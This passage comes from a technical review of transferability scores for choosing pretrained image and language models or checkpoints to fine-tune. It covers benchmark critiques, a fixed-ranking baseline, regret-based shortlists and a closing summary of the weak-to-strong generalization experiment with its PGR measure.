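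Spread moves every vector by exactly 1, whatever the scale of the features. In toy model A, the second coordinate goes from ±1 to ±2, and the alignment falls from 0.71 to 0.24. In B, it goes from ±3 to ±4, and the alignment falls from 0.11 to 0.06. A's score falls by two thirds and B's by less than half, but only because a step of 1 is larger relative to A's second coordinate. The printed formula for Attract also seems to have a sign error, since it pushes well-separated classes further apart.

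### What the gains from perturbation show

Khoba and colleagues tested the method on 11 ImageNet classifiers and 11 target datasets, with three kinds of training: full fine-tuning, training only the last convolutional block and the final linear layer, and training only the linear layer. The table gives the average weighted tau before and after perturbation.

| Score | Full fine-tuning | Last block and linear layer | Linear layer only |
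|---|---|---|---|
| N-LEEP | 0.57 → 0.70 | 0.42 → 0.62 | 0.62 → 0.59 |
| LogME | 0.54 → 0.70 | 0.51 → 0.55 | 0.28 → 0.45 |
| GBC | 0.51 → 0.62 | 0.47 → 0.50 | 0.27 → 0.46 |
| SFDA | 0.66 → 0.76 | 0.45 → 0.66 | 0.47 → 0.67 |
| NCTI | 0.70 → 0.77 | 0.54 → 0.69 | 0.61 → 0.61 |
| Average | 0.60 → 0.71 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.45 → 0.56 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 19.69% for full fine-tuning, which is the mean of five relative gains and corresponds to a rise of 0.11 in weighted tau. Of the 55 combinations of score and dataset, 41 improved and 13 got worse.

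The paper also reports that the original scores' average correlation drops from 0.59 to 0.47 when training is limited to the last block and the linear layer. (The values in its tables round to 0.60 and 0.48.) The average is lowest when only the linear layer is trained. The features stay frozen in that case, so the scores should do best there if changing features were the main reason for wrong predictions. Kazemi and colleagues, who trained heads for only two epochs, also found that the scores did no better when only the head was trained. LogME's average was 0.50 for heads and 0.53 for full fine-tuning, and SFDA's was 0.45 and 0.50.

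One possible explanation is that researchers developed these scores on benchmarks of full fine-tuning and kept the ones that did well there. Another is that the accuracies are not comparable. Khoba and colleagues took the full fine-tuning results from the SFDA paper and measured the others themselves. On SUN397, a dataset of scenes, a 50-layer network reaches 63.5% accuracy after full fine-tuning but 96.3% when only the last block and the linear layer are trained. Such a large gap in favor of partial training suggests that the two measurements used different data or procedures. Leaving out SUN397 hardly changes the averages of 0.60 and 0.48, but the other datasets may have similar problems.

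The last column of the table is also the best evidence that the gains do not come from modelling how features change. Perturbation raised the average by 0.11 both for full fine-tuning and for linear heads, whose features never change. The dimension reduction may explain part of the gain, much as a random projection improved the H-score in Ibrahim and colleagues' tests. Khoba and colleagues tested Spread and Attract separately, but their ablation does not show the effect of reducing the dimension alone.

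Perturbation also makes different scores agree. On SUN397, the five original scores had weighted taus between 0.27 and 0.94 for full fine-tuning. With perturbation, all five had taus of 0.79 or 0.80. For linear heads on the same dataset, the perturbed scores all had taus between 0.24 and 0.26, and three of the five had done much better without perturbation. The perturbed features apparently produce almost the same ranking of models whichever score is used, and that ranking fits the accuracies from full fine-tuning much better than those from linear heads.

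The evidence for SFDA is also mixed. Khoba and colleagues and Kazemi and colleagues both tested it on the same 11 architectures, using the accuracies from the original SFDA paper, but got averages of 0.66 and 0.50. On the aircraft photographs, their results had opposite signs, 0.61 and −0.22. These differences must come from the implementation or the pretrained weights. The gap of 0.16 between the averages is larger than the average gain from perturbation.

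Kazemi and colleagues also pretrained the networks on four smaller datasets. Averaging their results for each target gives 0.36 for SFDA and 0.31 for LogME, well below the roughly 0.5 that both reached with ImageNet networks. SFDA's small lead on these less familiar models counts in its favour. On the 12 self-supervised networks, however, Khoba and colleagues' LDA score averaged 0.70 after full fine-tuning and SFDA averaged 0.61, although LDA lacks SFDA's second stage, which imitates training. The two scores also differ in other details, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of that stage.

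Briefly training each model avoids having to guess how its features will change. Kazemi and colleagues train each model for two epochs on its own predicted labels and measure how far the distribution of its weights moves. Less movement gives a better score. For ImageNet networks and full fine-tuning, this score averaged 0.46, below LogME's 0.53, though it needs no target labels. Zhang and colleagues compute their score after one epoch of training with the correct labels. It ranked seven medical models better than LogME and TransRate did on two tasks, but the accuracies came from the group's own fine-tuning method, while LogME and TransRate were designed to predict ordinary fine-tuning.

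## Choosing language models and checkpoints (2021–2026)

The tests so far mostly concern image networks, which turn each image into one vector. A language model divides a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a vector for every token at every layer. Computing the H-score or LogME therefore requires first reducing these vectors to one per example.

### Layers and tokens

When each label applies to a whole text, such as whether a review is positive or negative, there are three common ways to represent the text as a single vector. BERT and similar encoders, which read the whole text at once, add a special token at the start whose vector can represent the text. Averaging the vectors of all the tokens also works for models that never learned to use such a token. The third option is the last token's vector, which suits models that read from left to right, as most text generators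 do, because no other token's vector can depend on the whole text.

Other tasks label every word, for example as part of a person's name, part of a place name or neither. Each word is an example, so even a modest number of sentences gives a large dataset. If a word is split into several tokens, its feature vector is usually the average of the token vectors or the vector of the first token.

The best layer depends on the task. The last layers may specialise in predicting missing words, much as those of a masked autoencoder specialise in reconstructing pixels. In *TransformerRanker*, Garbas, Ploner and Akbik (2024) describe a software library that can use the last layer, average all the layers, or score each layer separately and keep the highest score. They recommend averaging because it makes models with different kinds of pretraining easier to compare. Keeping the highest score requires one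 computation per layer and gives models with more layers more chances of a high score by luck.

### A benchmark with one winner

Kaichao You and colleagues tested LogME on images and on GLUE, a collection of English language tasks such as deciding whether one sentence implies another. *Evidence > Intuition* criticises the GLUE experiment for covering few models and tasks, and for relying on accuracies others had reported.

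*How to Determine the Most Powerful Pre-trained Language Model without Brute Force* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used the same approach with six encoders and eight GLUE tasks. The encoders were two versions of BERT, its successor RoBERTa and compressed copies of all three. RoBERTa had the best published result on every task, so the experiment could not test whether a score can be used to identify tasks that need a different model. The experiment by You and colleagues probably had the same weakness, since it used the same benchmark and similar published results.

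The survey uses two measures: Spearman's rank correlation, averaged over the tasks, and the mean reciprocal rank. The mean reciprocal rank is an average in which a score gets 1 for ranking the best model first, 1/2 for ranking it second, 1/3 for third and so on.

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| PARC | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| LogME | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| H-score with shrinkage | 0.90 | 0.60 |
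| SFDA | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| H-score | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| PACTran-Gaussian | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| N-LEEP | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| GBC | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| TransRate | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Random order (expected) | 0.41 | 0 |

Always ranking RoBERTa first would give a mean reciprocal rank of 1.00, higher than any score in the table. The differences between the leading scores are too small to interpret. For six models in random order, Spearman's correlation has a standard deviation of 0.45 on one task, or about 0.16 when averaged over eight independent tasks. Bai and colleagues also tried several feature dimensions for each method and kept the one that worked best, which is impossible without fine-tuned accuracies.

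PARC compares the similarity of each pair of examples in feature space with the similarity of their labels. LFC, the label-feature correlation from the work on kernels, does much the same, but its rank correlation here was never above 0.09. PARC compares the ranks of the similarities, while LFC compares their values. The version of PARC in the survey also apparently standardises the features first, which would remove the common mean that can distort LFC.

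One method measures the distance between each candidate's features and those of a model already fine-tuned on the target task. Its mean reciprocal rank was a perfect 1.00 with Euclidean distance but fell to 0.46 when Bai and colleagues switched to cosine distance, which ignores the length of the vectors. The perfect score may therefore reflect the length of RoBERTa's feature vectors more than RoBERTa's suitability for each task.

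LogME and six of the other methods ranked RoBERTa last on one task, judging the sentiment of film reviews. Most scores did better on sentence-pair tasks. Bai and colleagues suggest this is because BERT's pretraining included a sentence-pair task, which made the first token's vector more suitable for pairs. But RoBERTa's pretraining omitted that task, and LogME still ranked RoBERTa first on all six sentence-pair tasks.

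### Seven encoders on ten tasks

*Evidence > Intuition* tested LogME on ten tasks, and the best encoder differed from task to task. The seven encoders had 66 to 125 million parameters. Three were general models, and four were pretrained on medical text, scientific papers or tweets. Six tasks involved labelling whole texts or pairs of sentences, and four involved labelling words. The researchers trained every model with five random seeds, both with a frozen encoder and with full fine-tuning.

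LogME's correlation with performance was weaker after full fine-tuning. The table averages the paper's weighted tau values.

| Labels and feature vectors | Frozen encoder | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Whole texts, average of tokens | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Whole texts, first token | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Words, average of their tokens | 0.74 | 0.17 |

The drop on word-level tasks comes partly from DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. LogME ranked it first on all four tasks. This prediction was good for frozen encoders, where DistilBERT came first or second each time. But after full fine-tuning, it came between fourth and sixth of seven, while RoBERTa came first on all four tasks. DistilBERT has about half as many parameters as RoBERTa, so it may have less room to improve when its features change.

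With averaged tokens and full fine-tuning, LogME ranked the best model first on only two of the ten tasks, while always choosing RoBERTa would have been right on seven. LogME's top-ranked models scored an average of 5.0 points below the best model. About half of that gap came from one task, finding names in scientific text with only 200 training sentences, where DistilBERT's results varied widely between seeds. Without that task, the average gap was 2.8 points for LogME and 0.6 for always choosing RoBERTa.

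The paper also claims that the higher-ranked of two models was the better choice 71% of the time. This figure comes from applying the formula for unweighted tau to a weighted tau of 0.41, which 20 of the 32 setups exceeded. You and colleagues had made the same mistake. The figure is still about right for averaged tokens and full fine-tuning, where LogME orders 149 of 210 pairs (71%) correctly. LogME chose the best model so rarely because many of its mistakes were at the top of the ranking.

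The study also asked 12 language-processing practitioners to rank the same models. Their weighted tau values ranged from −0.54 to 1.00, compared with −0.20 to 1.00 for LogME, and were negative three times as often. The practitioners did worse when no model had specialised pretraining for the task's subject. Twelve people produce many more rankings than one formula, so some of the difference in range is expected. The practitioners' average would have been a better comparison, but the paper does not give it.

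### Averaging the layers

Garbas and colleagues report better results for word-level tasks. On three tasks of each kind, they fully fine-tuned the models, searching over training settings, and compared the resulting accuracies with the scores. The table gives weighted tau.

| Method | Whole texts | Words |
|---|---|---|
| H-score, average of layers | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| LogME, average of layers | 0.80 | 0.70 |
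| Linear head, average of layers | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Nearest neighbours, best layer | 0.63 | 0.55 |

LogME's 0.70 on words is much higher than the 0.17 from the earlier study. Averaging the layers may explain part of the difference, but the tasks and fine-tuning procedures also differed. The summary contains no results for the last layer alone, so it is unclear how much averaging helped.

Computing the H-score for a large encoder on a dataset of 22,000 sentences took about a minute on one GPU, including feature extraction. Garbas and colleagues also found that the ranking was about as good with much less of the dataset.

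In one demonstration, the H-score ranked 17 small encoders for classifying offensive German tweets and put mDeBERTa, a multilingual model, first. After fine-tuning, mDeBERTa reached an F1 score of 75.9, compared with 74.3 and 73.6 for the most popular multilingual and German models. The other 14 encoders were not fine-tuned, so one of them might have done better.

### Models that generate text

All the encoders in Bai and colleagues' survey and *Evidence > Intuition* are small models from 2018 to 2020. Choosing among current text generators is harder because a generation task may have no fixed set of classes, and many texts of different lengths may be acceptable. Treating every next token as a class would give tens of thousands of classes, most of them rare, and would count a good synonym as an error. Bai and colleagues list text generation as an open problem, and Garbas and colleagues consider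 existing scores unsuitable for it.

A text generator does keep its output head during fine-tuning, so its loss on the target texts is available before any training. But the model with the lowest loss at the start need not have the lowest loss at the end. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, instead fine-tune each candidate on small samples and extrapolate. Their law for the loss after training on $D$ examples is

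$$L(D) = \frac{B}{D_l + D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, and $B$ and $\beta$ determine how fast the loss approaches it. The term $D_l$ represents what pretraining has contributed to the task. Without it, the formula would be an ordinary power law, whose loss becomes infinite as $D$ goes to zero. A pretrained model starts from a finite loss, $B/D_l + E$. The loss changes little until $D^{\beta}$ is comparable with $D_l$, then follows the power law more closely.

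Two invented models, P and Q, show why the flat early phase matters. Both have $\beta = 0.5$. P has $B = 20$, $D_l = 20$ and $E = 1.5$, and Q has $B = 80$, $D_l = 40$ and $E = 1$.

| Training examples | Loss of P | Loss of Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| 100 | 2.17 | 2.60 |
| 1,000 | 1.89 | 2.12 |
| 10,000 | 1.67 | 1.57 |
| 100,000 | 1.56 | 1.22 |

P is better before training and in small trials, but Q is better with 10,000 examples or more. A fitted curve can predict this reversal only if the trials are large enough to show how fast each model's loss is falling. The law has four unknown values per model, so many curves would fit a few trials from the flat phase about equally well.

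Lin and colleagues report that their method finds a nearly optimal model with hundreds of times less computation than fine-tuning every candidate. *LensLLM* (2025) adds information from the tangent kernel to the same law. Its best reported results are a selection accuracy of 91.1% and an 88.5% reduction in computation. Neither paper's main results are directly comparable with the weighted tau values for encoders, because the models, tasks and measures differ.

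Small fine-tuning trials need not take more computation than a frozen-feature score. One training step takes roughly as much computation as three forward passes, so three epochs on 1% of the data take about 9% of the computation of one forward pass over the full dataset. Adding further trials, each on half as many examples as the last, would at most double that. However, a score can also be computed on a small sample, and training needs much more memory. The main advantage of the trials is that they measure the effect of fine-tuning directly.

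### Ranking models without running them

*ModelLens* scores candidate models without running them on the target dataset. It learns from 1.62 million published results covering about 47,000 models and 9,600 datasets. Its inputs are each model's name, description, size and architecture family, together with a description of the dataset, the task and the evaluation measure. The score adds a general term for size and family to a term for how well the model suits the dataset.

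The method is trained to order models correctly within each dataset and measure, because raw results on different measures are not comparable. During training, the identities of a random 10% of models and datasets are hidden, so the method has to use their descriptions and can therefore rank models and datasets that were not in its training data.

The table gives weighted tau on new datasets and new models. ZAP is an earlier method that also predicts performance from features of the model and dataset.

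| Test | ModelLens | ZAP | Parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 609 new datasets | 0.745 | 0.253 | 0.059 |
| 375 new models | 0.402 | 0.307 | 0.055 |

On the 84 new datasets for text generation, ModelLens averaged 0.60 and ZAP 0.10. The frozen-feature scores cannot handle these tasks. However, the published records mix fine-tuned models with models that received only instructions or a few examples. A high rank therefore means that a model is likely to have a good published result, but it may not gain much from fine-tuning.

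The only direct comparison with frozen-feature scores used eight image datasets. ModelLens averaged 0.37 and LogME 0.23, while asking GPT-5 to recommend models gave 0.20. Adding frozen features to ModelLens's inputs raised its average to 0.61, so at least on images, the features contained useful information that descriptions and past results lacked.

A harder test removed 13 recent families of language models, including Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, from the training data. The size-weighted tau on these families fell from 0.157 to −0.075, so the method ranked models from unfamiliar families no better than chance. It ranked the best model first in only 16% of tasks, down from 21%. The paper emphasises that the best model was still in the top ten 78% of the time, compared with 77% when the families were included, but this figure covers every task with at least ten candidates, and tasks with exactly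 ten count as successes whatever the ranking.

The paper also used ModelLens to choose models for routers, systems that send each question to one of several language models. On a set of factual questions, one router's share of exactly correct answers rose from 38.8% to 52.4%. However, replacing each original model with the newest one of similar size from the same family, where one existed, gave 50.8%, so most of the improvement was available without ModelLens.

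### Checkpoints of the same model

Among checkpoints, versions of one model saved at different points in pretraining, an earlier one can be a better choice for fine-tuning than the latest, even though the latest has learned from more data. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, after pretraining on 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. After further training to follow instructions, the version with more pretraining did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks.

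They attribute this to the weights becoming more sensitive as pretraining continues, so that the same change to them during fine-tuning does more damage to what the model has learned.

None of the tests described so far shows that a frozen-feature score can detect when longer pretraining makes fine-tuning worse. The closest is Li and colleagues' experiment on image checkpoints from different stages of training, but its average correlations do not show whether N-LEEP detected any such cases.

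Scores based only on frozen features and labels can miss differences in how checkpoints respond to fine-tuning. Suppose a checkpoint computes its only feature as $uvx$, where $x$ is the input and $u$ and $v$ are weights. One checkpoint has $u = v = 1$, and another has $u = 10$ and $v = 0.1$. Both produce the feature $x$, so they must get the same score. But if fine-tuning adds 0.1 to $v$, the feature becomes $1.1x$ in the first checkpoint and $2x$ in the second.

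Using gradients does not necessarily solve the problem. The tangent kernel of this feature is $(u^2+v^2)\,xx'$, which is about 50 times larger for the second checkpoint. The label-gradient correlation is unaffected by this constant factor, so it would be the same for both checkpoints. The initial speed of learning does depend on the factor, but a score based on speed would rank the second checkpoint higher, even though its feature is easier to disrupt.

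## A fixed ranking of models as a rival to the scores (2025–2026)

Anyone with a standard collection of models could rank them once, by size or past results, and reuse that ranking for every new dataset. A transferability score is worth computing only if it does better than this fixed ranking. In *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, Singh and colleagues compared the two on the benchmark used in many papers on vision scores, and the fixed ranking did much better.

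### Eleven networks in a nearly constant order

The benchmark's candidates are 11 convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet. Seven come from two families, the ResNets (with 34, 50, 101 and 152 layers) and the DenseNets (with 121, 169 and 201). The other four are GoogleNet, its successor Inception v3, and two small networks designed for phones, MobileNet and MNASNet.

The fixed ranking alternates between the two large families, from the biggest member of each to the smallest: ResNet-152, DenseNet-201, ResNet-101, DenseNet-169, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ResNet-34. GoogleNet, Inception v3, MobileNet and MNASNet follow in that order. The table compares the fixed ranking's weighted tau with those of the three best scores.

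| Dataset | Fixed ranking | LogME | N-LEEP | H-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 0.84 | 0.41 | −0.51 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| DTD (textures) | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| Food | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Pets | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Average | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Only the H-score on CIFAR-10 matched the fixed ranking. SFDA averaged 0.45, TransRate 0.20 and GBC 0.01.

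The fixed ranking does so well because the models' order by fine-tuned accuracy barely changes from one dataset to the next. ResNet-152 came first on eight of the ten datasets for which Singh and colleagues plot the ranks. Second place always went to ResNet-152, DenseNet-201 or ResNet-101, and the two networks designed for phones stayed near the bottom. With 11 models, the ten pairs that include the best one carry 40% of the total weight in weighted tau, so putting ResNet-152 first and ordering the rest at random would give an average weighted tau of about 0.40 on any dataset where ResNet-152 is best.

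Other benchmarks have a similar weakness. Singh and colleagues cite a comparison of vision transformers in which ViT-B came first on 8 of 11 tasks, and a comparison of object detectors in which YOLOv5m came first on 4 of 5. RoBERTa also dominated the early language tests.

### How much hindsight contributes

Singh and colleagues wrote the ranking after seeing the benchmark's results, and they acknowledge that it exploits the leaderboard's bias. The ranking does not follow model size alone. ResNet-101 ranks below DenseNet-201 despite having more than twice as many parameters, and Inception v3 ranks below GoogleNet despite having about four times as many.

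Ordering the 11 networks by parameter count requires no knowledge of the benchmark, and that order has a weighted tau of 0.63 with the fixed ranking. If the fine-tuned accuracies followed the fixed ranking exactly, parameter count would therefore score 0.63 on every dataset. They follow it only approximately, so the real figure could be somewhat higher or lower, but it is probably close to LogME's 0.57. The best transferability scores would then rank the models about as well as parameter count alone.

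Someone who had already fine-tuned the same networks on a few similar datasets would do much better than that. The rankings on the six datasets all resemble the fixed ranking, so they must also resemble one another, and the average of any five would probably predict the sixth about as well as the fixed ranking does. Hindsight matters less for this person, who could get the same information from earlier fine-tuning results.

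However, the fixed ranking may not hold for another laboratory's results. In You and colleagues' original LogME experiments, which used most of the same architectures, Inception v3 was close to the best choice on average, but the fixed ranking puts it ninth out of 11. Differences in pretrained weights or training settings could explain the conflict, and either would make a ranking copied from a published table less reliable.

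### Removing the largest models

Singh and colleagues claim, in the abstract listed at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, that benchmarks like this one make the scores look better than they are. The fixed ranking shows that the benchmark hardly tests whether a score can match models to tasks, and that the scores often miss an order that is nearly the same for every task. It doesn't by itself show that the benchmark inflates the scores' performance.

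Better evidence for inflation comes from a second experiment, in which they removed ResNet-152, ResNet-101, DenseNet-169 and DenseNet-201 step by step and recomputed each score's weighted tau on the remaining models. Weighted tau ended up below 0.6 for all the scores on every dataset except textures and pets. For each score, removing a single model caused a steep drop on at least one dataset.

Some of this instability is expected with a smaller pool. For a random order, Kendall's tau has a standard deviation of 0.23 with 11 models and 0.32 with seven. The paper also doesn't report a result for the fixed ranking on the reduced pool, which would be the obvious control.

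The paper describes the seven remaining models as one per family and concludes that no existing score works reliably among models of similar size. But the seven include both ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, and they range from about 3.5 million to about 27 million parameters. The experiment shows that the scores depend heavily on a few large networks, but it doesn't test a pool matched for size. Singh and colleagues recommend such pools for future benchmarks, along with datasets that differ in which model performs best.

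### Do larger score gaps mean larger accuracy gaps?

A ranking doesn't show how much accuracy a larger model would add, which a user may want to know because larger models cost more to run. Singh and colleagues therefore ask whether larger gaps in score correspond to larger gaps in accuracy. On the pets dataset, a LogME gap of 0.09 corresponded to an accuracy difference of 2.5 percentage points for one pair of models and 0.5 for another.

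To measure this in general, they take the differences in score and in accuracy for all pairs of models and compute the Pearson correlation between the two. They find it weak for nearly all the scores. The measure is less new than it looks. With $S_i$ for the score of model $i$, $T_i$ for its accuracy and $M$ for the number of models,

$$\sum_{i,j}(S_i-S_j)(T_i-T_j) = 2M\sum_i(S_i-\bar S)(T_i-\bar T)$$

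The same identity holds for the two sums of squares in the denominator. The correlation between the gaps therefore equals the Pearson correlation between scores and accuracies if each pair counts in both directions. The same paper describes Pearson correlation as too sensitive to scale for judging rankings, but it is a reasonable choice for judging gaps.

Some scores also look better in the paper's plots than in its summary. N-LEEP rises roughly linearly with accuracy on four of the six datasets, but on aircraft it falls as accuracy rises. Differences in LogME are meaningful for the best models on three datasets, and SFDA scores fit a line on most datasets. GBC and TransRate have no usable relation to accuracy. The slope of a fitted line can differ between datasets, and estimating it for a new dataset requires fine-tuning some models on that dataset.

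### Other pools of image models

Kazemi and colleagues also pretrained the same 11 architectures on four smaller datasets. LogME ranked these networks less well than the ImageNet versions, with an average weighted tau between 0.21 and 0.40 depending on the pretraining dataset. But SFDA did as well with networks pretrained on flower photographs (0.51) as with the ImageNet ones (0.50). All the feature-based scores did worse when the pool contained only simpler networks.

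One possible explanation is that large networks gain less from a small pretraining dataset, so size no longer separates good models from bad ones. Ranking the models by size would have helped to check this, but Kazemi and colleagues did not test such a ranking. Their ImageNet results also do not independently confirm the critique. LogME's and SFDA's values agree almost exactly between the two papers on five of the six shared datasets, so both groups probably used the same fine-tuned accuracies.

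*Analysis of Transferability Estimation Metrics for Surgical Phase Recognition* (Singh, Li and Al Khalil, 2025) used a pool of 15 models with less variation in size to identify the stage of an operation from video frames. Eleven of the models have between 23.5 and 31.9 million parameters, and they differ in architecture and in whether they were pretrained on everyday images or medical video. LogME reached a weighted tau of 0.83 on both a chest surgery dataset and a hysterectomy dataset, though the second was tested with only 12 of the models. TransRate's weighted tau was about −0.19 on both, and the H-score was inconsistent.

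This is a strong result for LogME in a pool where model size could help only a little. However, the study did not include a fixed baseline, such as the simple rule of preferring models pretrained on surgical video. The best model on the hysterectomies and two of the best three on the chest operations were pretrained on SurgeNet, a collection of such video.

LogME's success also depended on the best and worst models in the pool. On the chest operations, removing the three best models lowered its weighted tau to 0.24, and removing the three worst as well lowered it to −0.07. On the hysterectomies, removing only the best model reportedly lowered it from 0.825 to 0.36. The 0.36 can't be right under the standard formula. Removing one model can at most double the weight of any remaining pair, so the value should have stayed above about 0.6.

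The direction of the change is still believable, because any imperfect predictor does worse when the remaining accuracies are close together. In the surgical study, the critical range is 5 to 7 percentage points. Mistakes within such a range lose less accuracy than mistakes across the whole pool, though five points could still matter in an operating theatre.

The largest recent pool of models provides the least evidence about fine-tuning. Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, computed LogME for 170 vision models from 36 families on six datasets, and the order changed considerably between datasets. The family of DINOv3, a self-supervised model, came 4th on satellite images and 33rd on pets, while its predecessor DINOv2 ranged from 1st to 13th. If fine-tuned accuracy varied as much, a fixed ranking would be unlikely to predict it well. But Raju uses LogME as the measure of transferability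 without comparing it with fine-tuned accuracy, so some of the variation could come from errors in LogME.

Raju does show that LogME predicts how stable a linear head's accuracy is. He trained heads on 100 random halves of each model's features and measured how much their accuracy varied. Accuracy varied less for models with higher LogME on all six datasets, with correlations between −0.51 and −0.94 after controlling for how consistently different halves of the features reproduce the distances between images. LogME should predict this well, since it is itself a model of a linear head.

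### Regret and the three-model shortlist

Tang and colleagues tested a fixed ranking that does not rely on hindsight. They ordered their 23 models for medical scans by average rank on five segmentation tasks, then applied that order to four others: outlining head-and-neck tumours, kidneys with tumours, plaque in the heart's arteries, and "bridge vessels", another coronary target. Their pool also has different winners on different tasks, which the standard benchmark lacks.

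They judge each method partly by its regret, the performance that a user loses by fine-tuning only the models it recommends. If $A_k$ contains the $k$ highest-ranked models, then

$$\text{regret}_k = \max_{\text{all } m} T_m - \max_{m\in A_k} T_m$$

In the earlier example with four models, the first score's regret falls from 0.05 to zero if the user trains its top two choices, because the second is the best model. Unlike a rank correlation, regret ignores the order of the models outside the shortlist. It is also in the units of the task, so a user can weigh it against the resources needed to train one more candidate. Because regret depends on how much the candidates differ, it is useful to compare it with the regret of a random shortlist.

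The unit here is a point of Dice, which measures the overlap between predicted and correct outlines on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives averages over the four tasks.

| Method | Kendall's tau | Weighted tau | Regret, one model | Regret, three models | Best model in shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsightRank | 0.433 | 0.549 | 0.443 | 0.160 | 3 of 4 |
| Fixed ranking from other tasks | 0.490 | 0.371 | 3.574 | 1.126 | 0 of 4 |
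| CC-FV | 0.447 | 0.365 | 2.165 | 1.253 | 0 of 4 |
| GBC | −0.188 | −0.052 | 3.745 | 1.121 | 2 of 4 |
| LogME | −0.107 | −0.063 | 4.997 | 1.526 | 1 of 4 |

The H-score had the same regrets as LogME, and three models chosen at random would have an expected regret of 1.753.

CC-FV, a score designed for medical segmentation, combines how consistent a class's features are across patients with how varied the features are overall. Its tau of 0.447 would count as a success in most papers on these scores, yet its shortlist never included the best model and lost 1.253 points on average, only half a point less than random choice. GBC's ranking had a slightly negative correlation with the true one, but its shortlist was better because it included the best model on two tasks. With only four tasks, one lucky inclusion can change the average a great deal, so this result is not a reason to use GBC. It does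 show that a correlation over all 23 models is a poor guide to the quality of the top three.

The fixed ranking did about as well as CC-FV on every measure except the regret when choosing a single model. The best model varied so much between tasks that one fixed order was unlikely to put it first, and it never did. But some models were good on most tasks, and ranking by past results favored those models as well as CC-FV did using the new dataset. Tang and colleagues used a simplified version of CC-FV, with a separate variance for each feature instead of full covariances, and the original might do better.

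### Where the scores still win

CC-FV beat the fixed ranking by 1.4 Dice points for a user who trains only one model. InsightRank, Tang and colleagues' own method, beat the fixed ranking whether the user trains one model or three. Its shortlist had a regret of 0.160, and zero on the two tasks that did not involve the heart.

InsightRank compares models two at a time, using a statistic that depends on their architectures. For two convolutional networks, it picks the one whose frozen features put more voxels (the three-dimensional pixels of a scan) closer to the average of their own class than to that of any other class. For two transformers, it picks the one with smaller feature vectors. For a convolutional network and a transformer, it picks the one with the smaller margin between classes, whereas a separation score would favor the one with the larger margin.

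Tang and colleagues chose these rules by experiment, and the result depends on them. Using votes from all three statistics on every pair raised the shortlist's regret to 1.227, slightly worse than the fixed ranking's, although Kendall's tau improved from 0.433 to 0.480. The rules have so little theory behind them that they could easily fail on a pool with other architectures. They were developed without the four test tasks, which counts in their favour, but two of those tasks have unreliable labels. The plaque outlines are still under review, and 44 of the 546 bridge-vessel scans had no outline, so they were treated as containing no vessel in both training and testing.

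The method did less well on whole-scan predictions such as diagnosis or survival, where its shortlists never contained the best model. Averaged over five tasks, its top-scoring model fell short of the best by 31% of the range between the best and worst models, compared with 40% to 63% for the conventional scores. DINO3D came first on three of the five tasks, second on another and 14th on survival. Always choosing it would have been a good policy, but this is clear only in hindsight.

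Frozen features also worked better than simpler information in two of the earlier experiments. PACTran-Gaussian ranked image models better than sorting them by number of features did, and ModelLens improved when it used frozen features as well as past results.

Ranking models from past results also takes computation that the comparisons leave out. Tang and colleagues' ranking uses 345 fine-tuning runs, covering 23 models on five tasks with three data splits each. Those runs are worthwhile if the same pool of models is used for many later tasks. A newly released model has no past results, so a user would have to guess its rank from its size and family or compute a score.

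## Weak-to-strong gains and the features they depend on (2023–2025)

The tests described so far used correct labels for fine-tuning. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) instead fine-tuned strong language models on often wrong labels from weaker models. They meant the experiment as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The strong models nearly always became more accurate than the models that had labelled their data, but the size of the gain varied widely across kinds of task.

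### The experiment and its measure

For each task, Burns and colleagues first fine-tuned a small pretrained model on true labels and used it to label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels, a step called weak-to-strong training. Finally, they fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on true labels to find the strong ceiling.

Their measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR. EleutherAI, a research group that replicated the experiment, writes it as

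$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

If the weak model's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 70% and the ceiling is 80%, PGR is 10/20 = 0.5. PGR is 1 if the student reaches the ceiling, 0 if it only matches the weak model, and negative if it does worse than the weak model. PGR is noisy when the weak model is close to the ceiling. With a weak accuracy of 78% and a ceiling of 80%, a one-percentage-point change in the student's accuracy changes PGR by 0.5.

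The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The tasks were answering yes-or-no questions made from 22 language datasets, finding the best move in chess puzzles, and predicting which of two chatbot replies a person preferred (reward modelling).

| Tasks | PGR after ordinary fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student |
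|---|---|---|
| Language | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% with the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps between the models | PGR falls |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | No clear improvement |

Anyone forecasting these gains would have to explain this spread, and Burns and colleagues list the difference between language tasks and reward modelling as an open question. The forecast would also depend on the training method. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues added a loss term that rewards the student for confident predictions even when these contradict the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, using the same pretrained models and weak labels.

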